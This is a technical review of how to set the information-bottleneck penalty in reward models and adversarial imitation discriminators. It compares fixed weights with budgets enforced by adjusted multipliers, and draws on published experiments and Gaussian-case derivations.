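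They tested the idea on simulated robots that had to reach goals while keeping a cost for touching hazards below a limit. With dual ascent alone, the cost overshot or oscillated in most environments. Raising the step size reduced the oscillations, but at 0.1 the multiplier swung between extremes and the robots earned less reward. With a proportional term, the cost was steady for most step sizes above 0.0001 and rewards were still high for step sizes below 0.1, which made the step size much easier to choose. If the same holds for an information budget, adding a proportional term is a better remedy for slow correction than raising α.

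For the bottleneck, a proportional-integral (PI) rule would be

β ← max(0, β + α eₜ + κ (eₜ − eₜ₋₁))

where eₜ is the information cost minus the budget at update t, and κ is the strength of the proportional term. Suppose κ = 0.005 and β has risen to 0.1 while the cost stood at 20 nats. As the cost falls to the budget, the new term takes 0.0975 off β, almost all of the excess that dual ascent would need 20,000 updates to remove.

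Optimisers with momentum speed up ordinary training but are a bad choice for updating the multiplier. *On PI Controllers for Updating Lagrange Multipliers in Constrained Optimization* (Sohrabi, Ramirez and colleagues, 2024) shows that ordinary momentum is equivalent to a negative κ, so the multiplier rises more when the violation is shrinking and less when it is growing. In the paper's small classification test, momentum methods and Adam all failed to find the correct multipliers, while the PI rule succeeded.

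Their experiment on sparse networks measures how much overshoot can reduce accuracy. They trained image classifiers that had to keep at most 30% of the connections in each layer. With dual ascent, the layers ended between 5 and 28 percentage points below that limit, and test accuracy was 84.1%. With the PI rule, the layers ended within two points of the limit, and accuracy was 86.2%. Removing too many connections resembles compressing a code far below its budget, since both remove capacity that the constraint allowed the model to keep.

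A cruder remedy, called a dual restart, sets the multiplier to zero as soon as the constrained quantity falls below its limit. In the sparsity experiment it reached 85.3%, but some layers ended slightly over the limit. For an information budget, it would avoid the 20,000-update descent. But the measured information should settle at the budget, where batch noise often puts it slightly below, and each such reading would remove the whole penalty.

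Noise also affects the PI rule, because κ multiplies the difference between two noisy measurements. In a fairness experiment, Sohrabi and colleagues found that the plain PI rule made the multipliers unstable, and that using a moving average of the violation stabilized them. An information cost estimated from small batches would probably need to be averaged too.

Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Dual Optimistic Ascent (PI Control) is the Augmented Lagrangian Method in Disguise*, connect the PI rule to the augmented Lagrangian method, which dates from 1969 and adds a penalty on the square of the violation. For a constraint that must hold exactly, they prove that both methods produce the same sequence of network updates, given matching settings. For an upper limit such as an information budget, the sequences can differ, but both methods converge to the same solutions. A larger κ damps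 oscillations more, but too large a value can slow convergence. The best value depends on the unknown solution, so κ still has to be tuned. The result also assumes a single gradient step between multiplier updates. The bottleneck's training meets this condition, but a version that trained the discriminator to convergence each time would not.

*Constrained Paraphrase Consistency for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) still uses plain dual ascent to limit how much a detector's predictions change when someone rewords the text. The method's simplicity is an advantage when violations are small and training is long.

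### Controllers for the same cost in generative models

The closest precedents come from variational autoencoders (VAEs), networks that compress an input into a random code and reconstruct the input from it. Their training loss contains the same KL cost as the bottleneck. *ControlVAE* (2020) uses a non-linear PI controller to hold this cost at a chosen value by adjusting its weight. The motive is partly the opposite of Peng and colleagues', since in VAEs for text the cost often falls to zero and the code becomes useless. The controller therefore aims for an exact value and corrects deviations on both sides, whereas a budget only sets an upper limit. For a reward model, this could protect against collapse as well as excess information. (Some RLHF systems adjust the weight of the policy KL penalty in a similar way.)

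Rezende and Viola (2018), in *Taming VAEs*, constrain the other side of the loss. Their algorithm, GECO, minimises the information cost subject to a limit on the reconstruction error. They argue that people find it much easier to say how accurate a reconstruction should be than how many nats it should use. The multiplier, which here multiplies the error constraint, starts at 1 and changes by a percentage:

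λ ← λ × exp(α × violation)

This keeps it positive, and a moving average of the violation reduces the noise.

In a reward model, the equivalent would be to set a target for the prediction loss and minimise the information needed to reach it. An empty code has a loss of 0.693 on preference pairs, so with a target of 0.55 its violation would be 0.143, and the violation could never be less than −0.55 for any code. The multiplier could then move at a reasonable speed in both directions, unlike a multiplier for an information budget of 0.5. But noisy labels may make the target impossible to reach, in which case the multiplier grows without limit and the pressure to compress effectively disappears. An information budget doesn't have this problem, since an empty code always satisfies it.

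GECO still needs a lot of manual tuning in practice. *Towards Improving the Generation Quality of Autoregressive Slot VAEs*, a 2022 paper on models that represent images as separate objects, specifies the reconstruction target to three or four digits and varies it between datasets. Its rule of thumb is to choose a target that training reaches after about 20% of its steps. Once training reaches the target, the multiplier's learning rate increases tenfold so that the multiplier falls faster. Lowering the base learning rate from 0.00001 to 0.000001 made training less stable on one dataset, and the remedy was to restart from saved checkpoints. The same tenfold increase would cut the bottleneck's 20,000-update descent to 2,000.

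### What the developer still sets by hand

The budget replaces β as the main setting to choose, and a value that works for one task may not work for another. Peng and colleagues used 0.5 for every motion skill, but their budgets across all tasks vary by a factor of ten. For image generation, they report tuning only the budget. In the AIRL version, three codes share the budget: one for the reward and two for the terms that depend on the current and next states. A budget of 0.5 nats is therefore tighter there than it is for a single code.

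The step size has to suit the length of training. Over the 300 or so updates of the InfoRM simulations, a step size of α = 0.00001 would raise β to only 0.06 even if the measured information stayed at 20 nats, so preference learning would need a much larger step size or a proportional term.

The starting value of the multiplier β matters because β falls very slowly. Starting at zero leaves the discriminator almost unrestricted at first. Starting at 1, where the code should be empty, would be far worse, because β would need at least 180,000 updates to fall to 0.1 at the motion-imitation settings.

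The prior and the code dimension also affect how tightly a budget limits information. Peng and colleagues used a standard normal prior and, for motion imitation, 128 dimensions. With this prior, an encoder that gave every state a mean of 1 in one dimension would use up 0.5 nats of the budget without keeping any information. Training tends to remove this waste because it doesn't help classification, but until then the real limit on information is lower than I_c. Averaging the KL divergence over dimensions, which may have weakened InfoRM's β, would also weaken a budget. Over 128 dimensions, a nominal budget of 0.5 nats allows 64 nats in total, far too much to limit the accuracy of a two-class discriminator.

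## Are a weight and a budget the same choice written two ways?

In the ideal case, a weight and a budget are the same choice. Suppose a developer trains with a weight β, reaches the exact minimum of the loss and measures an information cost of 0.8 nats. No model that costs 0.8 nats or less can predict the labels better, because its total loss would then be below the minimum. The trained model is therefore the best one for a budget of 0.8 nats, so every weight has a matching budget. Every budget has a matching weight only under further conditions, which some reward models don't meet.

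### The slope of the information curve

Let F(R) be the most label information that a code can carry at an information cost of R or less. F starts at zero, never falls, and is concave, meaning that each further nat of cost adds at most as much label information as the one before. F is concave because two encoders can be mixed by tossing a coin for each input to choose between them and including the result in the code. The mixture's cost and label information are the averages of the two encoders' values, so every point on the straight line between two achievable points is also achievable.

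Minimising the weighted loss is equivalent to maximising F(R) − βR, and the maximum lies where the slope of F equals β. With a weight of 0.1, adding information lowers the loss until another nat of R yields only 0.1 nats about the label. With a budget, training settles at R = I_c, and the multiplier settles at the slope of the curve there. If the curve is strictly concave, its slope is different at every point, so each budget has exactly one weight. *Caveats for information bottleneck in deterministic scenarios* (Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk, 2018) cites a sufficient condition for strict concavity, which is that every label is possible for every input. The Bradley–Terry model meets this condition because any finite difference in scores leaves both choices some probability.

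### What noisy labels do to each setting

The curve has an exact formula when the input and the label are Gaussian, as Chechik, Globerson and colleagues (2005), in *Information Bottleneck for Gaussian Variables*, showed. Their β multiplies the label term, so it is the inverse of the weight used here. After conversion, their result for one feature and one label with squared correlation r is

cost = ½ ln[ r(1 − β) / (β(1 − r)) ]

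label information = ½ ln[ (1 − β) / (1 − r) ]

as long as β is below r. At or above r, both are zero. Solving the first equation for β gives the weight that matches a budget R:

β = r / [ r + (1 − r)e^(2R) ]

A Gaussian encoder can match the standard normal prior exactly in this case, so the formulas hold for the computable KL cost as well as for the mutual information. For cleaner labels (r = 0.5) and noisier ones (r = 0.2) they give:

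| | r = 0.5 | r = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Label information in the input | 0.35 nats | 0.11 nats |
| Cost at β = 0.1 | 1.10 nats | 0.41 nats |
| Label information at β = 0.1 | 0.29 nats | 0.06 nats |
| β that matches a budget of 0.5 nats | 0.27 | 0.084 |
| Label information at that budget | 0.19 nats | 0.07 nats |

The model uses less information on the dataset with noisier labels when the weight is fixed. Under a fixed budget, it uses 0.5 nats on both datasets, even though the last of that information is about three times as useful on the cleaner one.

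Across datasets, a fixed weight preserves more information about the labels than equal budgets with the same total. If a developer trains one reward model on each of these datasets at β = 0.1, the two models together use 1.50 nats and carry 0.353 nats about their labels. With a budget of 0.75 nats each, they carry 0.331 nats, about 6% less. Within one dataset there is no such difference, because the budget applies to the average over inputs and one multiplier sets the same penalty per nat for all of them. The two methods differ only when the labels change, either from one dataset to the next or, for a discriminator, as the policy improves.

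The contrast is sharper when several labels are available, such as separate ratings for helpfulness, accuracy and tone. In the Gaussian case, the code adds components of the input one at a time, strongest first, as β drops below each one's squared correlation. Chechik and colleagues plot a curve for four components with squared correlations of 0.9, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, on which a weight of 0.2 keeps three components and a budget of 1.5 nats keeps two. If the labels become noisier, so that all four squared correlations halve, the same weight keeps only two components, while the same budget keeps three. Encoding the strong components precisely is now less useful, so some of the budget goes to a weaker one. If that weak component is a shortcut, noisier labels make the code more likely to include it under a fixed budget.

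### When the input determines the label

Early in a discriminator's training, the expert's states and the policy's states often do not overlap, so the state alone determines the expert-or-policy label. Kolchinsky and colleagues show that the curve then consists of two straight lines. For equally common labels, F(R) = R up to 0.693 nats, the entropy of the label, and F is constant from there on. Each nat added to R along the first line adds a full nat about the label, so for any β between 0 and 1 the total loss is lowest at the corner, at 0.693 nats. At β = 1 every point on the first line gives the same total loss, and above 1 the empty code is best. No weight therefore makes 0.5 nats, or any other budget between zero and the corner, the unique optimum.

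All the budgets that Peng and colleagues used lie in that range. In theory, dual ascent would not settle on any value of β. With a budget of 0.5 nats, the full code is 0.193 nats over budget while β is below 1, so β rises. Once β passes 1, the code empties and is 0.5 nats under budget, so β falls. If the networks reached their optimum after every update, the code would be full for 72% of the updates and empty for the rest. It would use exactly 0.5 nats on average, but no single checkpoint would use that amount.

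Yet in the motion-imitation runs, the information did settle at the budget. One likely reason is that a Gaussian code cannot follow the straight line. For a code with one useful dimension and two fully separated classes, a numerical calculation gives a slope of 0.75 at 0.5 nats and 0.996 at 0.1 nats. These slopes are the matching weights, so each budget again has its own weight, but the weights for small budgets all lie just below 1. A developer who wanted 0.1 nats from a fixed weight would have to set it to within a fraction of a percent, so an adjusted multiplier is close to necessary when the discriminator's task is easy.

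Meeting a budget does not guarantee a useful code either. A code could reveal the label for a random 72% of inputs and be blank for the rest. It would carry 0.5 nats about the input and 0.5 nats about the label, which is the best possible result for a 0.5-nat budget, even though it drops labels at random. Kolchinsky and colleagues prove that a code of this kind exists at every point on the rising line. The information bottleneck scores it the same as a code at that point that groups similar inputs sensibly.

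### Bending the cost

Squaring the cost restores the match between weights and budgets. Kolchinsky and colleagues propose to maximise

I(Z;Y) − β I(X;Z)²

The penalty now grows at a rate of 2βR per nat. This rate increases with R, so it can equal the slope of F at only one point. When the input determines the label, that point is R = 1/(2β), as long as this does not exceed the value of R at the corner. A weight of β = 1 then gives a budget of 0.5 nats.

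They tested both penalties on MNIST. With the ordinary penalty, they could reach only three kinds of solution: an uncompressed code of about 8 nats, the corner at 2.3 nats, and an empty code. With the squared penalty, the number of clusters in the code fell from ten at β = 0.05 to six at 0.2, three at 0.5 and one at 2. The grouping was arbitrary. At β = 0.5, one run gave the digits 1 and 7 a cluster each and put the other eight digits in a third, while other runs at the same weight grouped the digits differently. A budget too small for the whole label makes the model merge some classes, and nothing in the objective makes it keep the distinctions people care about.

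Rodríguez Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund (2019), in *The Convex Information Bottleneck Lagrangian*, generalise the repair. Any increasing, strictly convex function of the cost will do, because the price of the next nat then always rises. One of their choices works almost as a budget without a multiplier. It penalises

β exp( η (cost − R*) )

where R* is the target and η is a large number. In their experiments η was 200, and the targets were 2 bits on MNIST and 16 bits on TREC-6, a set of questions sorted by type. On each dataset, different values of β led to nearly the same cost. The formula explains this insensitivity: where the curve has slope 1, changing β by a factor of a thousand moves the optimum by ln(1000)/200, or 0.035 bits.

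For a reward model, this is an attractive alternative to dual ascent because it has no multiplier that could take thousands of updates to fall. But the penalty is so steep that it can cause numerical problems at the start of training. The exponential overflows single-precision arithmetic once the cost is about 0.44 above the target, so an implementation would have to cap the exponent or increase η gradually. The PI rule for multipliers may provide a milder form of the exponential penalty's correction, because the squared penalty in the related augmented Lagrangian method also adds curvature to the cost.

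### The weight above which nothing is learned

In the Gaussian example the code is empty once β reaches r. Wu, Fischer and colleagues (2019), in *Learnability for the Information Bottleneck*, show that every dataset has such a threshold and that it equals the steepest slope of the curve, which for a concave curve is the slope at the origin. (They too put β on the label term, so the values below are the inverses of theirs.) If the labels are two equally common classes and a random share ε of them is flipped, their formula gives a threshold of

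(1 − 2ε)²

They tested this kind of noise on images of the digits 0 and 1 with 20% of the labels flipped. The formula predicts a threshold of 0.36, and the trained models learned nothing at weights above 0.31. Limited capacity may explain part of the gap. Networks with 128 units per layer needed a smaller weight to start learning than networks with 512, because a network too small to separate two classes affects the threshold the same way label noise does.

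For flipped labels one can also calculate the weight that matches a given budget:

| Share of labels flipped | Weight at which the code empties | Weight that matches 0.5 nats |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | none |
| 1% | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| 10% | 0.64 | 0.49 |
| 25% | 0.25 | 0.16 |

With 1% of the labels flipped, each budget has its own weight, but the weights for all budgets from 0.5 nats down to zero lie between 0.92 and 0.96. Kolchinsky and colleagues prove more generally that when labels are nearly deterministic, every weight gives a solution close to the corner. Even with 25% flipped, the weights for these budgets differ by a factor of only about 1.5, and all of them are above 0.16, the threshold at which the code becomes empty when 30% of the labels are flipped. A weight tuned to produce a small budget on one dataset can therefore produce no reward signal on a slightly noisier one.

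Wu and colleagues find that the threshold depends mainly on a large group of typical examples whose labels the model can predict with confidence. The overall error rate does not determine it. Suppose the best possible predictor is right on 73% of pairs. If every pair is equally uncertain, the threshold is 0.21. If 46% of the pairs are completely clear and the rest are coin tosses, the accuracy is the same but the threshold is at least 0.46.

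A developer can estimate the threshold before choosing a weight. Wu and colleagues train a classifier without a penalty, rank the examples by predicted probability for each class, and search for the group that gives the highest threshold. On the ten classes of CIFAR-10, with 20% label noise, the estimate was 0.954, which was also the largest weight at which a model beat chance. For a two-way label with both answers equally common, their theory gives a simpler estimate, the average of (2p − 1)², where p is the predicted probability of one answer. This estimate requires one unpenalised training run and well-calibrated probabilities, and developers can use it to decide which weights to leave out of a search.

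Learning may also proceed in several jumps. Wu and Fischer (2020) trained models on CIFAR-10 at many values of the weight β in *Phase Transitions for the Information Bottleneck in Representation Learning*. The information terms did not change smoothly with β, and accuracy rose in steps. At each transition, the model learned a new component of the relation between input and label, weaker than the previous ones. On such data, a small change in the weight can add or remove a whole component. A label with only two values has a single component at the start of learning, so a reward model may well have fewer jumps than a ten-class classifier.

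### Are preference labels deterministic?

Each pair of responses in a preference dataset usually appears once, with one label, so within the dataset the pair determines the label. Kolchinsky and colleagues point out that this holds for most real training sets, even where people would disagree about the right label. How much this matters probably depends on the length of training. In a single pass, like the one in the InfoRM simulations, a model cannot gain from memorising a pair it won't see again. Its performance depends on how well it can predict a new annotator's choice, which is noisy because annotators disagree. Over many passes, a large model can memorise individual pairs, and the labels become effectively deterministic.

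A one-to-one match between weights and budgets is also more plausible for preference reward models than for discriminators because a single response does not determine the label. Suppose all annotators rank responses by the same notion of quality and never make mistakes. The pair then determines the label, but a response that is better than 80% of the others wins only 80% of its comparisons. Since InfoRM encodes each response separately, each code can carry only the odds of winning. Deciding between closer responses requires more precise codes, so each additional nat settles fewer pairs. The returns therefore diminish gradually, and the sharp corner disappears.

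The same argument lowers the threshold, which for nearly empty codes equals the average of (2w − 1)² over responses, where w is the share of comparisons that a response wins. If the ranking is consistent, w is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the average is one third. By this calculation, the InfoRM loss as printed should empty the code at a weight of about 0.33 even with perfect labels. With 25% of the labels flipped, the threshold would be about 0.08, below the recommended β of 0.1. The calculation covers only nearly empty codes, so it does not rule out a better code with a much higher KL. But InfoRM still did well at β = 0.5, which strengthens the suspicion that its software averages the KL over the code dimensions.

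### No guarantee for neural networks

The equivalence argument assumes that training can choose any encoder and find the best one. Under that assumption, the problem is not convex in the encoder, but *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (Goldfeld and Polyanskiy, 2020) explains that it can be rewritten as a convex problem. This does not help with training a reward model, which means adjusting the parameters of a particular network. *Nonlinear Information Bottleneck* (Kolchinsky, Tracey and Wolpert, 2019) notes that the weighted and constrained objectives are both non-convex, so there is no guarantee of finding the global optimum of either.

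The coin toss that made the curve concave is also unavailable. A Gaussian encoder cannot switch at random between two different codes for the same input. The achievable curve may therefore sag between two good solutions. Imagine a network that can produce only three codes:

| Code | Cost | Label information |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 nats | 0 nats |
| B | 1 nat | 0.2 nats |
| C | 2 nats | 0.6 nats |

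With a budget of 1 nat, B is the best choice, but no weight selects it, because B beats A only if β is below 0.2 and beats C only if β is above 0.4. This is known in optimisation theory as a duality gap. Dual ascent with a budget of 1 nat would push β towards 0.3, where A and C are equally good, and the code could keep switching between them. The PI rule or a bent cost might hold the code near B, since both penalise C for overshooting the budget.

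The result of training can also depend on earlier values of β. Wu and colleagues prove that the empty code is a stationary point of the objective at every weight, so the gradient there is zero. Below the threshold, a small disturbance is enough to restart learning, but the first steps are slow because the gradient is still close to zero. If β overshoots and the code collapses, the information may return only long after β has fallen to a suitable value. Similar optimisation difficulties probably explain why the MNIST code in the experiments of Kolchinsky and colleagues collapsed at a weight of about 0.45, when the theory predicted 1. Because earlier values of β can affect the result, a developer who retrains using the final multiplier of a budget run as a fixed weight may get a different model.

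### Comparing published values

Two papers that report the same β or I_c may have used penalties of very different strength, because the effect of these values depends on several implementation choices. The table starts from a loss measured in nats that averages over labels and sums the information term over responses and dimensions. For each change to that loss, it gives the factor by which β or I_c must be multiplied to keep the penalty the same.

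| Choice in the software | Equivalent β | Equivalent budget |
|---|---|---|
| Both terms in bits | unchanged | × 1.44 |
| Cost averaged over the two responses in a pair | × 2 | ÷ 2 |
| Cost averaged over K code dimensions | × K | ÷ K |
| Prediction loss added up over the two classes, each averaged separately | × 2 | unchanged |
| Weight placed on the label term | 1/β | unchanged |

The fourth row applies to the loss that Peng and colleagues print. Their formula adds the average loss on expert states to the average loss on policy states, so the total is twice the average over all states. The information cost is still a single average over both. A multiplier of 1 in their formula is therefore as strong as a β of 0.5 in the standard form, and a perfectly separable discriminator would lose its code at a multiplier of 2 instead of 1. The budget is not affected, because dual ascent adjusts the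 multiplier to meet it in either form.

Nonlinear penalties are more sensitive to units. With a linear penalty, β has no units, so its value is the same whether both terms are in nats or bits. With a squared penalty, β has units, and a value chosen for nats has to be multiplied by 0.69 for use with bits. Kolchinsky and colleagues use the squared penalty on MNIST and report their results in nats, while Rodríguez Gálvez and colleagues use the same penalty and dataset but report theirs in bits.

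Nats per label is the most neutral unit for comparing discriminators with preference models. A discriminator has one label for each state and a preference model has one label for two responses, so a budget of 0.5 nats per label is 0.5 nats per state in motion imitation but 0.25 nats per response in preference learning. Even in the same units, the strength of a given weight depends on how noisy the labels are, and the right budget depends on the task. If authors reported the measured information cost in nats per label next to their β or I_c, a reader could place a weight or a budget on the same curve.

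## What happened when fixed weights and budgets were compared directly?

In the most direct comparison in reward learning, Peng and colleagues (2018) trained a discriminator with each of several fixed weights and with a multiplier adjusted to meet an information budget. The adjusted multiplier produced the best policy. They made this comparison on only one skill, and it seems no one has published a replication. Their other experiments compare a budget with no information penalty, or with a different kind of penalty, so they are weaker evidence on how to set β.

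### Learning to run from a video

In this test, a simplified two-dimensional character with 12 degrees of freedom had to learn to run from a video, which Peng and colleagues rendered from a recorded motion at 64 × 64 pixels per frame. The discriminator compared the video with images of the character, so it could use any visible difference between them. Policies trained with GAIL or rewarded for matching the video pixel by pixel did not learn to run. Only a policy trained with variational adversarial imitation learning (VAIL), which puts an information budget on GAIL's discriminator, learned the gait. Peng and colleagues also mapped which pixels affected the discriminators most. With the budget, these pixels formed coherent patches around the character, while GAIL's map had less structure.

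Policies trained with a fixed β that was too small did no better than those trained with GAIL. Large fixed values smoothed the discriminator's output and sped up early learning, but the policy ended up worse. Adjusting β during training to meet an information budget of 0.5 nats worked best overall.

The size of the advantage is hard to judge because Peng and colleagues report only learning curves for this result, not final scores. They used three random seeds per method in their motion-capture experiments but do not say how many they used in this test. Still, the curves cross, as one would expect if the right weight falls as the policy improves.

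### Could a finer grid or a schedule match it?

The fixed weights may have lost only because the tested values were too far apart. Peng and colleagues describe the values only as too small or too large, and a weight in between might have led to both fast learning and good final performance.

The example of flipped labels gives a rough idea of how likely that is. As the share of unpredictable labels rises from 1% to 25%, the weight that matches a budget of 0.5 nats falls from 0.92 to 0.16. A compromise weight of 0.38 would hardly restrict the discriminator at the start, and the code would carry no information once the best achievable accuracy fell below 81%. No fixed weight can replace the multiplier in this example, however fine the grid of weights tried. Real states differ in many features at once, so a real code would lose information more gradually, and a good compromise is more plausible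 than the example suggests.

A schedule could match the multiplier, because the networks respond only to the current β. Recording β after every update of the adjusted run and replaying the values with the same random seed would produce identical training. The multiplier is therefore one way to find a schedule. Peng and colleagues report no test of whether a schedule found once also works for other seeds and skills, which is what matters in practice. Based on their curves, an obvious candidate would start with a large β and lower it as the policy improves. It might even beat dual ascent, which lowers β very slowly.

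The comparison also does not account for the work of choosing settings. The adjusted run needed a budget and a step size, and Peng and colleagues do not report how many values of each they tried first. A fair test would give both methods the same number of tuning trials.

### Five skills with one budget

In the motion-capture experiments, a humanoid with 34 degrees of freedom learned each skill from a single recorded clip. Peng and colleagues measured the average error of its joint rotations in radians. The last column is the simple average over the five skills.

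| Method | Backflip | Cartwheel | Dance | Run | Spin kick | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL | 0.74 | 0.84 | 1.31 | 0.17 | 1.07 | 0.83 |
| GAIL with noise in the last hidden layer | 0.67 | 0.72 | 1.14 | 0.14 | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| GAIL with a gradient penalty | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| VAIL | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| VAIL with a gradient penalty | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
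| Hand-written reward | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.20 |

The budget reduced GAIL's average error by 60%. Noise alone achieved about a third of that reduction, so most of the benefit came from the limit on information. The budget helped a lot on the four acrobatic skills and only a little on running, which GAIL already imitated well.

Some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. On the dance, VAIL's error was 0.40 ± 0.21 radians, and the gradient penalty reduced it to 0.15 ± 0.01. But falls raise the error as well as poor imitation. When the character's torso touches the ground, the episode ends, and the policy gets the maximum error of π for the rest of the 20 seconds. A policy that otherwise danced equally well would add 0.25 radians to its average error, the whole difference between the two results, by falling about 1.7 seconds before the end.

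The discriminator's architecture reduced the error more than the budget did. Every GAIL and VAIL run in the table used a discriminator whose weights change as the character progresses through the clip. When Peng and colleagues reimplemented an earlier adversarial method with a standard discriminator, its average error was 1.55. Their own version of GAIL lowered that error by 0.72, compared with 0.50 for adding the budget.

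A single budget of 0.5 nats worked for all five skills, which is an advantage if it holds more widely. But the table includes no results for fixed weights or other budgets, so a single β might also have worked for all five.

### Moving a reward to a mirrored maze

Peng and colleagues also tested whether a learned reward still works in a new environment. Each method learned a reward from an expert's demonstrations of steering a point through a maze. The researchers then used that reward to train a new policy in a mirror image of the maze. They used two mazes, the C-maze with one internal wall and the S-maze with two. The table gives the average true return and standard deviation over five runs. Higher returns are better, and the two columns have different scales.

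| Method | C-maze | S-maze |
|---|---|---|
| AIRL | −15.3 ± 7.8 | −0.2 ± 0.1 |
| AIRL with a gradient penalty | −9.14 ± 0.4 | −0.14 ± 0.3 |
| AIRL with a noisy code, β = 0 | −25.5 ± 7.2 | 62.3 ± 33.2 |
| AIRL with a budget | −10.0 ± 2.2 | 74.0 ± 38.7 |
| AIRL with a budget and a gradient penalty | −9.18 ± 0.4 | 156.5 ± 5.6 |
| Expert | −5.1 | 153.2 |

On the C-maze, adding the information budget to the noisy code raised the return from −25.5 to −10.0. But a gradient penalty without any bottleneck reached −9.14, and adding the budget to it made no difference.

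On the S-maze, the gradient penalty alone failed, but the two penalties together matched the expert. Peng and colleagues conclude that performance drops on both mazes without the constraint, but the S-maze result is weak support because the difference between 62.3 and 74.0 is about half its standard error. Even without a constraint, the noisy code produced most of the improvement over plain AIRL. They report no run that combines the gradient penalty with a noisy code at β = 0, so it is unclear whether the best result needed the budget.

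A run with β = 0 is also a poor substitute for a run with a fixed weight, because it doesn't limit the information at all, and a developer using a fixed weight would tune β to a positive value. The maze experiments therefore test the effect of limiting information, but not whether an adjusted multiplier enforces the limit better than a tuned weight would.

The budget can also make transfer worse. In the mirrored version of the C-maze, rewards from GAIL gave a return of −24.6, and rewards from VAIL gave −65.6. GAIL's discriminator does not normally provide a reusable reward, and limiting its information did not change that.

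### Tuning the budget

Peng and colleagues used a budget of 0.5 nats for the C-maze and tightened it to 0.05 for the S-maze because the S-maze was more complex. They don't report results for the S-maze at 0.5, so the benefit of the tighter budget is unknown. They also changed the weight of the gradient penalty, from 0.1 on the C-maze to 0.01 on the S-maze. Across all their experiments, this weight ranged from 0.01 to 10, a factor of a thousand, while the budget varied by a factor of ten. This is mild evidence that a budget needs less adjustment between tasks than the weight of an unrelated penalty.

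For image generation they tuned the budget and kept the other settings from an existing implementation. The measure was the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images, and lower is better. On CIFAR-10, the results were:

| Image generator | FID |
|---|---|
| No stabilisation | 63.6 |
| Noise without a constraint | 30.7 |
| Budget | 24.8 |
| Spectral normalisation | 23.9 |
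| Gradient penalty | 22.6 |
| Budget and gradient penalty | 18.1 |
| Budget and spectral normalisation | 71.8 |

Spectral normalisation rescales each layer of the discriminator to limit how quickly its output can change. The tuned budget alone did slightly worse than either this method or a gradient penalty. Combining the budget with the gradient penalty helped, but training tended to diverge when the budget was combined with spectral normalisation. On the CelebA faces, an unstabilised generator scored 7.64 and the combination of budget and gradient penalty 7.25. Peng and colleagues think the existing architecture was already so well tuned for these images that little improvement was possible. All the image runs with a bottleneck used an adjusted multiplier, so they also don't compare budgets with fixed weights.

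### Later tests of VAIL

*Intrinsic Reward Driven Imitation Learning via Generative Model* (2020) later compared budgets of 0.2 and 0.5 on the same tasks, three Atari video games, with five seeds each. The GAIL column gives the better of two versions with different reward formulas.

| Game | GAIL | VAIL, budget 0.2 | VAIL, budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space Invaders | 228.0 | 549.4 | 426.5 |
| Beam Rider | 285.5 | 2,864.1 | 2,502.7 |
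| Breakout | 2.5 | 36.1 | 27.2 |

The paper describes the results for the two budgets as similar, but the tighter budget scored higher on all three games, by 14% to 33%. This may be chance, given the small number of games and the lack of any reported spread for the averages. Both budgets beat GAIL by much more than they differed from each other, so having a budget mattered more here than its exact value. However, this is a narrow test, because the two budgets differ only by a factor of 2.5 and neither is close to the 0.05 that Peng and colleagues used on the S-maze.

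In the experiments in *VILD* (2019), which used demonstrations of mixed quality, VAIL did not improve much on GAIL. *VILD* attributes this to VAIL compressing information from both the demonstrators and the agent. Another likely reason is that the discriminator has to label every demonstration as expert, including the bad ones, so training does not push the bottleneck to keep the features that separate good demonstrations from bad. Changing β or the budget would not add information about which demonstrations are good.

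VAIL was still in use in 2025, when *Beyond-Expert Performance with Limited Demonstrations* made it one of three parts of a reward, alongside a bonus for exploring new states and a reward from a generative model. The paper credits VAIL with good imitation but not with stability, which the bottleneck was supposed to improve.

### Other ways to restrain a discriminator

In the largest study of adversarial imitation, *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) trained more than 500,000 agents on ten tasks. They compared seven ways to regularise the discriminator but did not include the bottleneck. Spectral normalisation did best overall, though gradient penalties, dropout (switching off random units during training) and weight decay (shrinking the network's parameters) were only slightly worse. On the four easiest tasks, regularisation made little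 or no difference.

These results cast some doubt on the 2018 baselines. Without a regulariser that acts inside the network, agents did much better when the discriminator learned slowly. Its best learning rate was 100 to 300 times lower than the policy's. In the motion-capture experiments of Peng and colleagues, the discriminator's learning rate was four times the policy's. The two studies used different optimisers and reinforcement learning algorithms, so the ratios are not directly comparable. But a slower discriminator might have given GAIL some of the improvement attributed to the budget in the table.

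Orsini and colleagues also warn that varying one setting while holding related ones fixed can lead to misleading conclusions. The running experiment did this with β. To avoid the problem, they draw all settings at random and report the 95th percentile of the scores for each option, which is roughly what a developer could expect after trying 13 random configurations. Comparing fixed weights and budgets this way would show which gives better policies for the same amount of tuning.

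Spectral normalisation is a constraint, like a budget, but it needs no multiplier. Dividing each layer's weights by their largest singular value enforces the limit exactly at every update. Orsini and colleagues used a limit of 1 per layer throughout. No equally simple rescaling of a Gaussian encoder keeps the average information it transmits within a budget.

Four of the five researchers who introduced the bottleneck later published a character-animation system without it, *AMP* (Peng, Ma and colleagues, 2021). They train a discriminator on large collections of unlabelled motion clips and use a gradient penalty with a fixed weight of 10 instead of an information budget. The penalty adds to the discriminator's loss five times the average squared gradient of its output at recorded motions. When they removed the penalty, performance fluctuated widely during training and the final motions had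 visible faults. They call the penalty the most vital component of the system.

This replacement does not show that the bottleneck was the worse regulariser. Peng, Ma and colleagues credit it with much more realistic motion than earlier adversarial methods. They object that the 2018 system needed a variable to synchronise the policy with the clip, which limited each policy to one motion. The bottleneck did not cause that limitation, and a discriminator could use a bottleneck without the variable. They report no direct comparison with VAIL. The published errors are not comparable either, because the newer ones are in metres, measured after aligning the two motions in time, and the older ones are in radians.

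The newer system shows that a fixed weight can work in adversarial training, at least for a different penalty. *C-GAIL* (2024) also supports this. It adds a regulariser derived from control theory to GAIL, with one coefficient set by hand. In general, every value tested brought the policy to the expert's performance earlier and with less oscillation than plain GAIL.

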